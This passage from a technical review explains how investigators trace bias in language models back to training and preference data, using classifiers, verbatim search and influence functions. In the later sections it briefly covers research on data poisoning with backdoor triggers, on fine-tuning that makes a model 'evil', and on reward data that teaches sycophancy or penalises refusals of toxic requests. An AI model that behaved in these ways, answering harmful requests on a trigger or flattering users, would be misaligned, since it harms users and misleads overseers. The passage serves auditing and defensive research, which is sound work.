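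Two models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as leaning, the team used that label. If the two models gave opposite leanings, the team used Gemma's label.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
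| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 SFT set | Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 DPO set | Olmo 3 DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Classifier errors matter more to these ratios than chance, which has little effect because the samples are large. Even for the SFT set, where only 523 documents leaned right, the 95% interval runs from 5.75 to 6.90.

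The team tested the classifiers on 2,923 news articles that people had labelled. The classifiers found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. They were right about 83% of the articles they labelled left-leaning and 80% of those they labelled right-leaning. They did better on 145 documents from Dolma, finding 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones. Because they missed a larger share of the left-leaning documents in both tests, the true ratios could be higher than those in the table.

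However, neither test measures how often the classifiers give an ordinary web page a political label. Neutral articles made up only 39% of the news test, and the Dolma test had no neutral documents. In the full Dolma 3 sample, 94% of documents were labelled neutral. If the classifiers wrongly gave a political label to just 2% of non-political pages, those errors would make up almost a third of all the documents they called political. If the errors tended to go in one direction, they could change the ratio considerably. Reading a few hundred of the documents labelled left or right would show whether this happened.

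The classifiers also follow a human-written prompt, which defines left-leaning as "Democratic/progressive" and right-leaning as "Republican/conservative", and so applies American party categories to text from many countries. It lists "estate tax" as a left-leaning term, although that is the tax's legal name, and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. The classifiers may also have political leanings from their own training, which could affect what they classify as neutral.

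As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 popular US news outlets and found that 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones, depending on the corpus. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so the result would have been nearly the same if every outlet had contributed equally. The check also isn't independent of the classifiers, because it covered only documents they had already labelled left or right.

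The SFT set has few political documents, and their topics may explain its high ratio. Two of the most common topics have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect", which suggests documents in which an assistant declines to stereotype a group of people. If the classifiers counted many of these as left-leaning, the ratio may come partly from safety guidelines rather than political ones. An investigator should read examples from each common topic before looking for a political instruction.

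### What the correlation with model opinions shows

To compare the data with the models' opinions, the team had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether each political document supported or opposed eight policies, such as expanded social welfare or restrictive migration. The stance of a dataset on a policy is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In the Pile, for example, 2,697 documents supported a "liberal society", which covers civil rights and gender equality, and 887 opposed it. The stance is therefore 1,810 / 3,584, or about 0.51.

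These labels are less reliable for some policies than for others. On a test set of 200 documents, GPT-5.4 mini's precision, the share of its labels that were correct, ranged from 69% for law and order to 86% for migration. The two people who labelled the test set also disagreed fairly often. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.66 and fell to 0.48 for restrictive financial policy.

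To measure the models' stances, the team used 239 statements from European voting guides, including the one about free childcare. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement, varying the wording and the prompt. They then correlated each model's stances on the eight policies with those in its training data. The correlation was between 0.91 and 0.96 for the Olmo 3 checkpoints, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, which often gave no valid answer. The average over all seven comparisons was 0.88.

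Each correlation is based on only eight points, so the confidence intervals are wide. Falcon 2's 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's includes zero. Olmo 3's correlations after SFT (0.96) and after DPO (0.93) are too close to show which stage had more influence.

The choice of policies is a more serious problem. Four of them are left-leaning and four are right-leaning, so any left-leaning model or corpus will have mostly positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest. A hypothetical model that scored +1 on every left-leaning policy and −1 on every right-leaning one would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, calculated from the published document counts. The correlation for Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, is 0.88.

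The high correlations therefore show mainly that the models and their data lean the same way. One could test whether models lean furthest on the policies where their data lean furthest by reversing the scores on the four right-leaning policies, so that a positive score always means left-leaning, and recalculating the correlations. Ceron and colleagues have some evidence of this pattern for only one policy, law and order, on which both the data and most models have weak stances.

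A model's correlation with its own data is also weak evidence that its bias came from that data, unless the model correlates less with other data. The four pretraining and mid-training datasets correlate with each other at 0.93 or more. Olmo 3's base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3, which correlates at 0.96 with RefinedWeb. Together, these figures imply a correlation of at least 0.76 between Olmo 3 and RefinedWeb, even though RefinedWeb is Falcon 2's corpus. The team chose the three model families because their named datasets don't overlap, but all three draw on Common Crawl.

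Ceron and colleagues say their results don't establish a cause. The opinions of Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the final model's, so the bias could have come from either the web text or the assistant material in the mid-training data. Changing the political balance of one dataset at a time, retraining the model and measuring its opinions again would test each explanation directly.

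### Searching for the model's own words

Another approach is to take a particular answer and search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for several Olmo models. For Olmo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. In a test on 98 conversations, it took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

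The tool is fast because its makers sorted the corpus in advance. Their index lists the position of every token, ordered alphabetically by the text that runs from that token to the end of the corpus. To find a phrase, a program checks whether the phrase comes before or after the middle entry, then repeats the step on the half where the phrase would be. Searching 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps.

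OLMoTrace runs a search for the text beginning at each token of the answer. For the answer "the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", one search starts at "the", the next at "Space", and so on. Each search finds where its text would belong in the list. The entry with the longest match must be next to that place, so the program has to check only the two neighbouring entries. The searches run in parallel.

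The program then removes matches inside longer ones and doesn't let a match continue past the end of a sentence. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, favouring long matches with rare words. For each match, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how many important words they share with the prompt and answer.

Liu and colleagues used the tool to check facts against their sources and to find the origins of phrases that seemed original. In a Tolkien-style story, for example, "I'm going on an adventure" matched fan fiction about hobbits. They also found that a calculation in a correct answer to a competition problem appeared word for word in the post-training data.

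OLMoTrace is most useful for tracing bias when the bias appears in set phrases. Suppose an assistant keeps using the same unusual slogan about a government. If the slogan occurs in 40 SFT examples from one source, the investigator knows which examples to read and whose instructions to ask for. But a match doesn't show that the model learned the phrase from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion. Many of the documents OLMoTrace retrieves are only loosely related to the answer. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o gave the five top-ranked documents an average relevance of 1.50.

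Exact matching works poorly when a model changes the wording. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured this for computer code. They cut fragments from a collection of 100,000 programs and replaced some of the repeated names in them with random strings. They then tested whether OLMoTrace and their own system, HybridSourceTracker, could find the original program. The score is 100 if the right program always comes first in the results and 50 if it always comes second:

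| Fragment length | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did better on the shortest fragments, which rarely contained a changed name. In longer fragments, each changed name broke the match into short pieces that many programs share. HybridSourceTracker first uses a neural network to find 100 similar programs, then compares them by how many small pieces they share with the fragment, so a few changed names matter less. Its scores come from a mixture of changed and unchanged fragments, which may make the gap look somewhat larger than it is.

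The fragments came from the collection itself, not from a model, so the test measures how well the tools find a known source after a simple change. Exact matching would probably do worse when a model paraphrases an opinion, because a paraphrase changes far more than a few names.

Some biases come from many documents rather than a single source. A model may write about male engineers because thousands of pages do, although none of those pages shares more than a few words with its answer. Reading ten of them wouldn't show an investigator how many other pages mention female engineers. Counting phrases is more useful here, and the index behind OLMoTrace can do that too. An investigator could compare how often "the engineer and his" and "the engineer and her" occur in the corpus.

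### Describing what preference data reward

In preference data, the bias may lie in the difference between two answers, so classifying each answer separately can miss it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for describing these differences without deciding beforehand what to look for.

They first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. To find out what a feature means, they show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and ask what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then labels 300 other pairs using that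 description, and they keep the feature only if the labels match its activity better than chance.

The last step relates the features to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature in answer A relative to answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice among answers of similar length. The team reports the effect as a change in win rate, the share of comparisons that an answer wins.

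They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Some of the results were:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
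| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

On LMArena, members of the public vote for the chatbot answer they prefer out of two. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, they found that correct refusals of toxic requests had lost to answers that often contained unsafe material. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains a model on conflicting preferences about refusals.

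The result for sustainability probably reflects annotators rejecting answers that missed the point, rather than their political views. Of the annotators for Community Alignment, 75% described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. In one example, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting clothes to protect the environment. Another user wanted help building a website and was told to choose a host that runs on renewable energy.

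The dataset's makers had prompted a single model to write four answers reflecting "diverse values", which may explain why sustainability came up where it wasn't relevant. Annotators sensibly preferred answers without it, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize sustainability in general. Probably no one asked for that, and the bias would have come from the prompt and the annotators' choices together.

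The guidelines for annotators aren't enough to predict what a model learns from a dataset. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. But PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differed more in content. Annotators can express preferences only about differences between the answers they see, so an investigator also needs the instructions used to generate those answers.

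The features predicted the annotators' choices with an average accuracy score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for a trained reward model. They did much worse on HH-RLHF, at 0.59 against 0.79, which leaves much of what annotators preferred there unexplained. One reason may be that the method examines only the answers and not the prompts, so it can't easily distinguish a preference against sustainability from a preference against irrelevant advice.

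Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues also compared their method with *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), in which a language model reads pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. Across five datasets, 43 of the new method's 50 leading features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for the earlier method. The earlier method also failed to detect the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena.

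All of this evidence is correlational, but the team also ran an experiment in which they swapped the winning and losing answers in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. One trained on the altered votes scored 46.2%, and its scores on other abilities, such as mathematics, didn't change significantly.

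The experiment shows that changing a small, identifiable set of votes can make a reward model much safer, though the team didn't train an assistant with it. It doesn't show how much those votes contributed to the original score, because swapping the answers also adds 1,000 examples that favour refusals. Removing the pairs and retraining would measure their contribution directly.

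## Estimating which training examples caused a behaviour

Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a given example had been absent from training. Investigators need to know this to show causation, because finding a model's wording or political leaning in its training data doesn't show that the data caused it.

The most direct way to test whether a training example caused a bias is to remove it, retrain the model and measure the bias again, but this takes far too long. Itzhak and colleagues needed about five days to fine-tune OLMo once, so testing each of their roughly 350,000 examples this way would take about 4,800 years. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out that even approximate versions of this test take hundreds of training runs.

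Retraining is also noisy, and variation between random seeds would hide the effect of almost any single example. Most researchers therefore estimate the effect from one trained model, using influence functions. Statisticians developed these in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

### How an influence function works

Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts one example. The gradient of the average loss is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the average loss rises as that weight increases. At the best weights, the gradient is zero.

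Now give one example, z, a little extra importance, ε. It pushes the weights away from their old position with a force of ε × g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of its own loss. As the weights move, the loss on the rest of the data rises and pushes back. The curvature matrix H (the Hessian) describes how quickly this resistance builds up in each direction. The weights settle where the two forces cancel:

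H × shift + ε × g(z) = 0

shift = −ε × H⁻¹ g(z)

In a dataset of n examples, each one contributes 1/n of the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The last step is to turn the shift in the weights into a change in behaviour. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-odds of agreeing that childcare should be free, and let q be its gradient. Then:

change in m when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × q · H⁻¹ g(z)

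The query gradient q shows which weights the behaviour depends on. The example's gradient g(z) shows how the example pushes on the weights, and it is close to zero if the model already predicts the example well. The inverse curvature H⁻¹ converts that push into movement. A weight moves little if changing it would spoil predictions on many other examples, and a lot if it would hardly affect them. An example therefore has a large influence if it moves the weights that the behaviour depends on. (Some papers reverse the sign and report the effect of adding the example.)

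For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate it. The crudest ignores curvature and compares the two gradients directly. K-FAC, a finer approximation, treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two much smaller matrices. EK-FAC adds a correction to K-FAC.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a true minimum. Language model training usually stops before that point, and H may then have no inverse. The standard fix is damping, which adds a small positive number to the curvature in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such fixes move the estimate away from the true effect of removing the example. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues,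 2026) avoids the inverse by sampling how the loss varies around the trained weights.

### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight w makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The model predicts that every data point equals w, and its loss on a data point x is ½(w − x)². If the pretraining data are 0, 0, 0 and 4, the best weight is their average, 1. The curvature is 1, and the gradient for the 4 is 1 − 4 = −3. The influence function estimates that removing the 4 would change the weight by ¼ × (−3) = −0.75. The true change is −1, because the remaining data average 0. The estimate is too small because one example in four is a large share of the data. In this model, the error would be negligible with a million examples.

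Next, fine-tune the model on data that average 3. If fine-tuning found the best weight for the new data alone, the result would be 3 whatever the pretraining data had been. Real fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually stays near them. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, represent this with a penalty on the distance between the two sets of weights. They treat the fine-tuned weights as the θ that minimizes

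L_ft(θ) + (α/2) × ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

where L_ft is the average fine-tuning loss, θ_pt stands for the pretrained weights and α is the strength of the penalty. In the one-weight model, the minimum is at (3 + α × w_pt) / (1 + α), where w_pt is the pretrained weight. Removing the 4 lowers the pretrained weight from 1 to 0, but the effect on the final weight depends on α:

| Penalty strength α | Final weight with the 4 | Final weight without the 4 | Change |
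|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.82 | 2.73 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.27 | −0.91 |

Later training can thus hide an earlier cause. With α at 0.1, someone who removed the 4, repeated both stages and tested only the finished model might mistake the 0.09 change for noise. But the 4 moved the pretrained model by one point, and much of that effect would reappear if another developer fine-tuned the same base model more lightly, so it is worth estimating influence on the base model as well as on the assistant.

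The table also shows how much the answer depends on the assumed penalty. Developers don't normally fine-tune with this penalty, and Bao and colleagues add it afterwards to make the calculation possible. A penalty strength (α) of 1 gives the same results as fine-tuning that stops halfway, since halfway from 1 to 3 is 2 and halfway from 0 to 3 is 1.5. But an analyst can't tell from the finished weight which value of α is right, and will conclude that half of the 4's effect survived if they assume 1, or about a tenth if they assume 0.1.

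### From a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

For a full-sized model, Bao and colleagues derive this score for a pretraining example z:

influence = q · (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ g_pt(z)

Here g_pt(z) is the example's gradient in the pretrained model, H_pt and H_ft are the curvatures of the pretraining and fine-tuning losses, and I is the identity matrix. Read from right to left, the formula converts the example's gradient into a shift in the pretrained weights, converts that into the resulting shift in the fine-tuned weights, and compares the result with the query gradient.

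The published formula leaves out a factor of α. A shift in the pretrained weights reaches the fine-tuned weights multiplied by α × (H_ft + αI)⁻¹, but the formula has only (H_ft + αI)⁻¹. In the one-weight model with α at 0.1, this gives 0.91 instead of 0.09 as the fraction of the shift that survives. The omission doesn't affect the ranking of pretraining examples, because the same factor multiplies every score, but the scores can't show how much of a bias comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

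With the factor restored, the formula also suggests which pretraining effects survive fine-tuning. In a direction in weight space where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, the surviving fraction is α / (h + α). This fraction falls from near 1 where the fine-tuning data hardly constrain the weights to near 0 where the constraint is strong. This fits the earlier results, in which ordinary post-training left stereotypes largely intact while stances on immigration followed the fine-tuning data. However, nobody has tested the formula on those biases.

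To apply the formula to language models, Bao and colleagues replace both curvature matrices with damped EK-FAC approximations and fold α into the damping. They analyse only the large weight matrices inside each layer. To avoid computing a gradient for every pretraining document, they convert the documents into embeddings and score only those closest in meaning to the query.

Their tests support parts of this procedure:

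- In a model with about 1.6 million weights, the EK-FAC scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with those from a slower numerical method. They took about 4 seconds per query instead of 15 minutes, after 70 minutes of preparation. This measures how well EK-FAC approximates the formula, not how well the formula predicts retraining.
- In two pairs of base and fine-tuned models, fine-tuning had moved the weights by no more than 8% of their overall size. The weights do stay close, as the penalty assumes, but this doesn't determine α.
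- In BLOOMZ-560m, a small fine-tuned model, the multi-stage scores found sentences stating a given fact better than single-stage scores or word matching did. The advantage over single-stage scores nearly disappeared at the highest damping, and even the best results were far from perfect.

They also asked dolly-v2-3b, an assistant with about 3 billion weights, where fortune cookies originated, and it wrongly answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score states that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made a similar cookie in the 19th century. Bao and colleagues count the article as highly relevant, but it contradicts the answer it supposedly influenced. Its relevance is also weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because the similarity search had already restricted the candidates to relevant documents.

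### Attribution across a whole pretraining corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) ranked an entire corpus without preselecting documents. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, which holds 160 billion tokens by their count, and scored all 365 million passages against 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, but the compressed gradients still take up 87 terabytes. It also scales every gradient to the same length, because without this step long and irrelevant passages filled the top of the rankings.

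For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact. The figure was 84.5% for BM25, a standard word-matching method that doesn't use the model. But TrackStar's passages affected the model more. When Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's.

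"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" concludes that the passages which state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's prediction. Similarly, the examples that cause a bias may not look like the bias. The paper measures a passage's effect by training the finished model on it for one extra step. This test favours TrackStar, because its gradient scores estimate the effect of such a step. Adding a passage at the end of training is also different from removing it from the beginning.

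Some of the results are hard to accept as causes. The top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit was about a comics podcast. The top passage for Alemayehu Shumye's death in Addis Ababa was the biography of a Californian professor with the same first name. This second passage could be a real influence, because the model may guess a person's city from their first name.

TrackStar also found fewer passages stating a fact when the fact was very common. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such facts early, and that the passages that taught them then produce little gradient. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes also form early in pretraining, so tracing them may run into the same problem. An investigator could therefore compute the scores at an early checkpoint as well.

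### Checking the rankings by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions against training data known to have caused a behaviour. They trained small GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained each without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or supported a chosen fact. If only the model trained on all the data had learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences must have contributed, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

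With the largest model and the best method, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set when the pattern was the use of words like "few" and "all" after "there are". The figure was only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where word matching reached 100%, and at most 35% for facts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both.

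Scaling the gradients to equal length had helped Chang and colleagues with long passages, but it may have caused a different error here. Among the top results for facts, 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

According to the published figures, retraining without the supporting sentences removed fewer than half of the facts that the full models had learned. The models could apparently infer many of the remaining facts from related text or from general tendencies, such as which cities are capitals. A bias may likewise survive after a developer deletes every passage that expresses it.

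For two of the grammatical patterns in the study, scoring sentences by their influence on the correct version alone worked poorly. Subtracting their influence on the incorrect version worked better, because this cancels whatever the two versions share. The log-odds of agreeing rather than disagreeing about childcare involves the same subtraction, so it is a better query than the probability of one particular answer.

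Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the models are small by current standards. Chang and colleagues found that as models grew, influential passages were more likely to state the fact, so larger models might do better. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting the data.

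### Querying a trait instead of an answer

A bias such as flattery can appear in thousands of differently worded answers, and using any one of them as the query brings in irrelevant words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended violence and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. For this answer, ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

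Kowal and colleagues, most of them at the research organization FAR.AI, replace the answer with a trait. They start from a direction v in the model's activations, the numbers that a layer computes while processing text. The direction corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy or "evil". The behaviour to explain is then how far the activations point in that direction:

m = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the activation for a test prompt x. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. For the revenge answer, this version pointed to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

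To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They then removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the model and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. Removing those examples lowered the rating in every case, and Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-ranked examples raised the rating. For insecure code, they report a rating of roughly 1% with the full dataset and around 10% with only those examples.

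Concept Influence is no faster than the method it improves on, but two rougher versions are. These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples, not counting the work of inverting the curvature matrix:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The vector filter measures how far each training example's activations point along v, without computing gradients. Projection difference takes this measurement and subtracts the same measurement for the answer the model would have given anyway. Both work well when the training examples resemble the behaviour. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which don't look evil even though training on them can make a model evil.

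On OASST1, a real collection of assistant conversations, the vector filter did best. Training Qwen2 7B on all the English data raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but raised its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score but an evil rating of 0.8. Some of this reduction may come from using less data, since the evil rating generally rose with the amount of training data.

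For political bias, someone would first have to find a direction that represents, for example, support for immigration. If that direction also represents formal language or American topics, the ranking will reflect those instead. Retraining without the top-ranked examples, as Kowal and colleagues did, is a good way to detect this mistake.

### Attribution in preference data

In preference training, each example is a pair of answers, so the loss has to change. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use the standard loss for reward models:

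loss = −log σ(r_win − r_lose)

where σ converts the difference between the two answers' scores into the probability that the marked winner is better. The gradient of this loss is proportional to 1 minus that probability. If the reward model gives the marked winner an 88% chance, the factor is 0.12. If it gives the marked winner only 12%, the factor is 0.88. Pairs whose marks contradict what the reward model has learned therefore push hardest, which helps influence functions find labelling errors.

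Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one experiment they reversed the preference labels on 6.6% of the pairs to favour longer answers, and in another they reversed 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. To define each behaviour, they used a separate set of pairs in which the better answer was concise or free of flattery. They then looked for training pairs that made the reward model worse on that set. This method found the reversed pairs better than GPT-4o or several outlier-detection methods.

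The method measures bias relative to the comparison sets. If the better answer in a set were always the long one, the same calculation would flag pairs that favour short answers. Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original data, where people judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. That rate is informative only when compared with the rate among ordinary pairs, because annotators often disagree about which answer is more helpful.

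Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, extended the approach to SFT and DPO. They trained four models with up to 7 billion weights on a mixture of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The share of stereotyped statements the models agreed with rose from less than 40% to over 80%, mostly during SFT. In one training example they examined, the user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the preferred answer begins "Some stereotypes are well-founded, others are not."

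They suspect that such examples are only part of the cause. Training on helpful answers may teach a model to agree with users in general, including users who express a stereotype. If so, many of the responsible examples don't mention any group of people, and a search for stereotypes in the data would miss them. Influence scores could in principle find these examples.

The team also averaged the scores for each training stage, but these averages can't show which stage contributed most. They divided each score by the largest in its stage, so the stages have no common scale. For reinforcement learning, they analysed only the reward model, which leaves out whatever the language model learned from its own attempts.

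### Causes and lookalikes

Comparing internal representations instead of gradients over all the weights also saves computation. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this representation gradient tracing. For each training example and for the unwanted answer, the method records two lists of numbers at one layer. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, which shows how that activation would have to change to produce the answer. The method joins the two lists and ranks the training examples by how similar their joined lists are to that of the unwanted answer.

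The tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions mixed with a small number of planted examples. Some contained harmful answers, and others taught the model to misbehave when a trigger appeared. In every test, at least 96% of the 250 highest-ranked examples were planted. The best of six other methods reached 29% on harmful answers and 8% on triggers.

These are excellent results for finding planted data, but the score measures similarity and doesn't estimate what removing an example would do. Harmful requests resemble each other and differ from ordinary instructions, so a method can find them without identifying which examples caused the behaviour. A harder test would include examples that look harmful but teach the opposite behaviour.

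Jiao and colleagues built such a test, though not for this method. In the toxicity and bias task of DATE-LM, fewer than 100 unsafe examples are hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. The harder version adds safe lookalikes, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would get about 0.01. The attribution scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B:

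| Method | Without lookalikes | With lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS, a refined gradient method | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods lost much of their accuracy because they ranked many refusals as if they were unsafe answers. WildGuard, which needs only the text and not the trained model, was hardly affected. Representation gradient tracing might separate refusals from harmful answers better than plain similarity does, because the two usually begin with different words and so produce different gradients.

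Despite its name, the task doesn't test political or national bias, because its unsafe examples come from collections about toxic or dangerous requests. If a good classifier for the bias exists, starting with it takes less compute than estimating which examples caused the bias. But a classifier finds text that expresses the bias, whether or not the model learned the bias from it. To test whether the examples LESS ranks highest cause unsafe behaviour, Jiao and colleagues removed the top 30 and retrained the models, which became safer.

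### Biases spread over many documents

Rankings are least useful when a bias comes from the general balance of a corpus. If the one-weight model trains on a million documents, of which 600,000 have the value 1 and 400,000 have the value −1, the weight settles at 0.2, a slight tilt toward 1. Removing any one of the 600,000 documents changes the weight by less than a millionth. They all have exactly the same influence, so a list of the top ten would be an arbitrary choice among them.

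Scores are more informative when summed over a group. If 10,000 of those documents come from one website, their summed scores predict that removing the site would lower the weight by 0.008, and the true decrease is 0.0081. Sums are less reliable in a real model because documents can substitute for one another. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies redundant documents and distracting text as two reasons attribution performs poorly. To reduce these errors, its method scores each token separately and computes the document's score from the highest token scores.

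In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) estimated the influence of groups of training documents on Olmo 3 7B, because they considered scores for single documents too noisy. They sorted web documents and PDFs from the model's pretraining corpus into 576 groups by topic and format, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. They sampled about 10,000 documents from each group and averaged their influence on benchmark questions. The most influential groups for questions about social situations were clearly different from those for questions about science.

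As a check, they used unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular data. The score on social questions fell more when the model was made to forget the groups with the most influence on social reasoning, such as literature, than when it was made to forget random documents on the same topics. The team calls this partial causal evidence. Unlearning can damage a model in ways that leaving the data out from the start would not.

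The same approach could show whether support for a policy comes mainly from news sites, forums or academic papers. But Matlin and colleagues took their query gradients from the assistant and their document gradients from the base model, and treated the curvature of fine-tuning as the identity matrix. This ignores differences in curvature between directions, which determine which effects of pretraining survive fine-tuning. Some of the influential groups may therefore matter more to the base model than to the assistant.

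### From an example to an instruction

The methods here that use gradients or activations need the model's weights and can rank only the documents that the investigator has, so open weights alone are not enough. The verbatim matching in OLMoTrace doesn't need the weights, but it still needs the training text. Matlin and colleagues list Olmo, Pythia and the models trained on Common Pile, an openly licensed corpus, as the families that meet their requirements for open data and checkpoints.

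Even with full access and an accurate ranking, the investigator has identified only training examples, not an instruction. An SFT answer has the same gradient whether an annotator wrote it under a guideline or another model produced it without one, so the investigator has to look up where the highest-ranked answers came from and which instructions applied to that source.

Instructions to remove text are even harder to find this way, because the removed pages are not in the training data and so never appear in the ranking. An investigator can compute the gradients of pages that a blocklist deleted and use the same formula to estimate the effect of adding them, but only if someone kept the pages.

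## Following a bias through reward signals and model-written data

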